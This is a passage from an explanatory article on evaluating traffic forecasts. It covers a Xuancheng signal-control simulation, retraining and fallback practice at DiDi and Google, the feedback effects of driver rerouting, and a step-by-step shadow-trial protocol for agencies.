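An accurate forecast can still fail to improve a decision. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, tested this in a simulation of nine junctions in Xuancheng, China. They reconstructed the traffic from 29 days of April 2023 records and kept the last seven days for the final test. Their method examines each stage between the forecast and the traffic light.

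The model predicted the number of vehicles entering the area in each of the next 15 minutes. Its MAE was 4.0% lower than that of the historical average. A second model also predicted which way vehicles would turn, and its MAE was 3.9% lower. Turn predictions matter because a total for an approach road doesn't show whether the left-turn or straight-ahead signal needs more green time.

The forecast's 90% ranges contained 90.7% of all readings but only 75.7% of readings at times of high demand, when a controller most needs a reliable range.

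The researchers found and corrected two timing errors in their earlier tests. One controller had used the complete count for a minute before that minute was over. Another, which received the true future arrivals, had counted some vehicles twice. They also found that seven of the nine junctions had only one usable signal setting, so no forecast could change a decision there.

The researchers then compared five ways of controlling the traffic lights from 7:00 to 8:00. *MaxPressure* gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. The other three adaptive controllers simulate the next 60 seconds under each possible light setting and choose the best. Queues are in vehicle-seconds, so ten vehicles waiting for a minute count as 600. The last column gives the share of road-time when at least 80% of a road's storage space was occupied.

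| Controller | Queues | Nearly full roads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 1,069,814 | 13.6% |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 9.6% |
| 60-second simulation, no new arrivals | 851,022 | 10.4% |
| The same, with the forecast | 902,821 | 10.3% |
| The same, with true future arrivals | 879,866 | 10.0% |

Adding the forecast made queues 6.1% longer than assuming that no more vehicles would arrive. Even knowing the true future arrivals made them 3.4% longer. Seven days are too few to be sure of either result. Resampling the days gave effects from 12.9% worse to 1.2% better for the forecast, and from 7.2% worse to 3.1% better for the true arrivals.

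In principle, the controller could use information about future traffic. In an artificial case with a burst of vehicles about to arrive on one approach, providing this information cut the controller's own estimate of cost by 61.5%. With the reconstructed traffic, the likely problem was its internal simulation. When two movements compete for green time, the simulation divides the green between them, while the test environment serves vehicles in order of arrival. The recorded times were also when vehicles began their trips, which may differ from when they reached the area. More information could therefore have made the controller rely more heavily on wrong queue estimates, though the researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

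The study suggests a simple first test, which is to give the controller the true future traffic. If that doesn't help, a slightly better forecast is unlikely to help until someone fixes the controller. The study covers one small area with real choices at only two junctions, so it doesn't show that forecasts are useless for traffic lights.

### What goes wrong after launch

A model that expects readings from every sensor can fail badly when some stop reporting, as tests with missing inputs on PEMS04 and PEMS08 showed. Live services therefore need a simpler forecast in reserve. Google Maps uses sums of current or usual travel times in its fallback systems. DiDi, which retrains its model hourly, similarly keeps the previous version if an update takes more than 15 minutes or changes the weights by more than 10% overall. A fair score has to include the fallback forecasts, since drivers receive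 those too.

Google reported that traffic fell by up to 50% worldwide when lockdowns began in early 2020. Its models had relied on a longer history, so the company changed them to give priority to the previous two to four weeks, because an average over a shorter period reflects a change sooner. For example, if a road's usual rush-hour speed rose overnight from 30 mph to 60 mph, a 17-week average would still be only about 35 mph three weeks later, while a three-week average would be 60 mph.

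When travel habits are stable, averaging over fewer weeks makes the forecast noisier. The right length of history depends on how often those habits change.

**Retraining.** Lyu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates help by switching them off one at a time on 21 days of Beijing trips from 2024. The full system updates every hour on the latest trips. At midnight it discards those hourly changes, returns to the previous night's model and updates that model on several weeks of data. The full system's MAE was 110.2 seconds.

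| Version | MAE (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Hourly and nightly updates | 110.2 |
| Nightly updates only | 112.5 |
| Full retraining every day | 114.7 |
| Hourly updates only | 118.6 |

Hourly updates alone performed worst, because each day began with a model that had adapted to the previous day's temporary conditions. Adding hourly updates to the nightly ones lowered the error by only 2%. An agency without DiDi's engineers could retrain only nightly and lose little accuracy, at least in weeks like these.

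Retraining can also introduce new errors and change forecasts without explanation. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when the loss from stale forecasts, multiplied by the probability that conditions have changed, exceeds the loss from changing the model. Suppose stale forecasts would take up 50 hours of an agency's staff time a week, and a second model trained on recent weeks suggests a 60% chance of a lasting change. The expected loss is 30 hours, so retraining is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. MixTTE uses a related trigger. It compares the current state of each road link with its state at the same time in previous weeks and updates only when an unusual share of links differ. In Suzhou, this cut the average training time per update from 36.6 to 7.8 seconds.

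**Drivers who reroute.** Drivers can prevent a forecast jam, just as operators can by acting on a warning. In the lane-drop example from the first section, 4,400 vehicles an hour approach a place that can carry 4,000. If a navigation service forecasts a jam and 10% of the drivers take another road, 3,960 arrive and no jam forms. A model later trained on that morning's data may learn that 4,400 approaching vehicles don't cause a jam and forecast a clear road, so that everyone returns to the bottleneck.

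Navigation services can measurably change traffic. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe a six-month experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps steered some trips away from about 100 congested segments per city. Changing the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips raised speeds by about 2% on those segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which simulated four services in three cities, also found that route recommendations substantially changed which roads drivers used.

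The ten-city experiment used a *switchback* design, with the new routing active across a whole city one day and inactive the next. Assigning drivers at random would not have worked as well, because rerouted drivers free up road space for the comparison group and so change its speeds. DiDi's random assignment of trips works well for comparing the accuracy of two estimates, but it can't show how the estimates affect traffic.

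### A shadow trial before adoption

In a shadow trial, a new system makes live forecasts that nobody acts on. The forecasts therefore can't alter traffic by influencing drivers or operators, and the trial shows how the system handles delayed or missing data.

1. **Choose the decision and the score.** Write down what the forecast is for, such as setting ramp meters 30 minutes ahead, and which measure will decide the result. For warnings, fix the number of false alarms that operators will accept. Changing the measure after seeing the results makes success too easy.

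2. **Choose the baselines.** Run the agency's current method, persistence and the historical average plus regression on the same live feed. For jam warnings, add a rule that warns at the usual hour.

3. **Freeze the system and record everything.** Store each forecast with the time it was issued and the readings that had arrived by then. If the supplier plans to retrain regularly, let it do so on a fixed schedule and record each version. Don't allow changes by hand during the trial.

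4. **Run it for long enough.** Suppose the new system's error is 2% lower on an average day, and this difference varies from day to day by 5 percentage points. Detecting the gain with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 49 days, or more if neighbouring days are alike. Rare events need longer. A bottleneck that jams 11 times in 64 workdays will jam about six times in seven weeks, so the agency needs to combine many places or extend the trial. The period should include a holiday, with its results listed separately.

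5. **Score against independent measurements.** Time some trips with number-plate cameras or test cars, because a faulty detector can affect both the forecast and the reading that scores it. Report errors by horizon, at peak hours, at the onset of jams and after incidents. Count late or missing forecasts as failures, or score whatever the fallback system would have shown instead.

6. **Break things deliberately.** Cut off a tenth of the sensors, delay the feed by ten minutes and skip a model update. Lyu and colleagues did the last of these, and their system still made smaller errors than a model with no updates at all.

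7. **Test the decision.** Replay the recorded days in a simulator with the baseline forecast, the new forecast and the true future. If the true future doesn't improve the outcome, repair the control method before paying for better forecasts.

8. **Switch it on every other day.** If the earlier steps go well, let operators use the forecasts on alternate days and compare delays. Since a week has seven days, each weekday falls into both groups within a fortnight. On days when operators act on the forecasts, judge the system by delay, not by forecast error.

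After adopting the new system, the agency should keep the simple baseline running beside it. The baseline takes almost no computation, and if the new system's skill relative to it stays below zero for a week or two, operators can return to the baseline while someone finds the fault.
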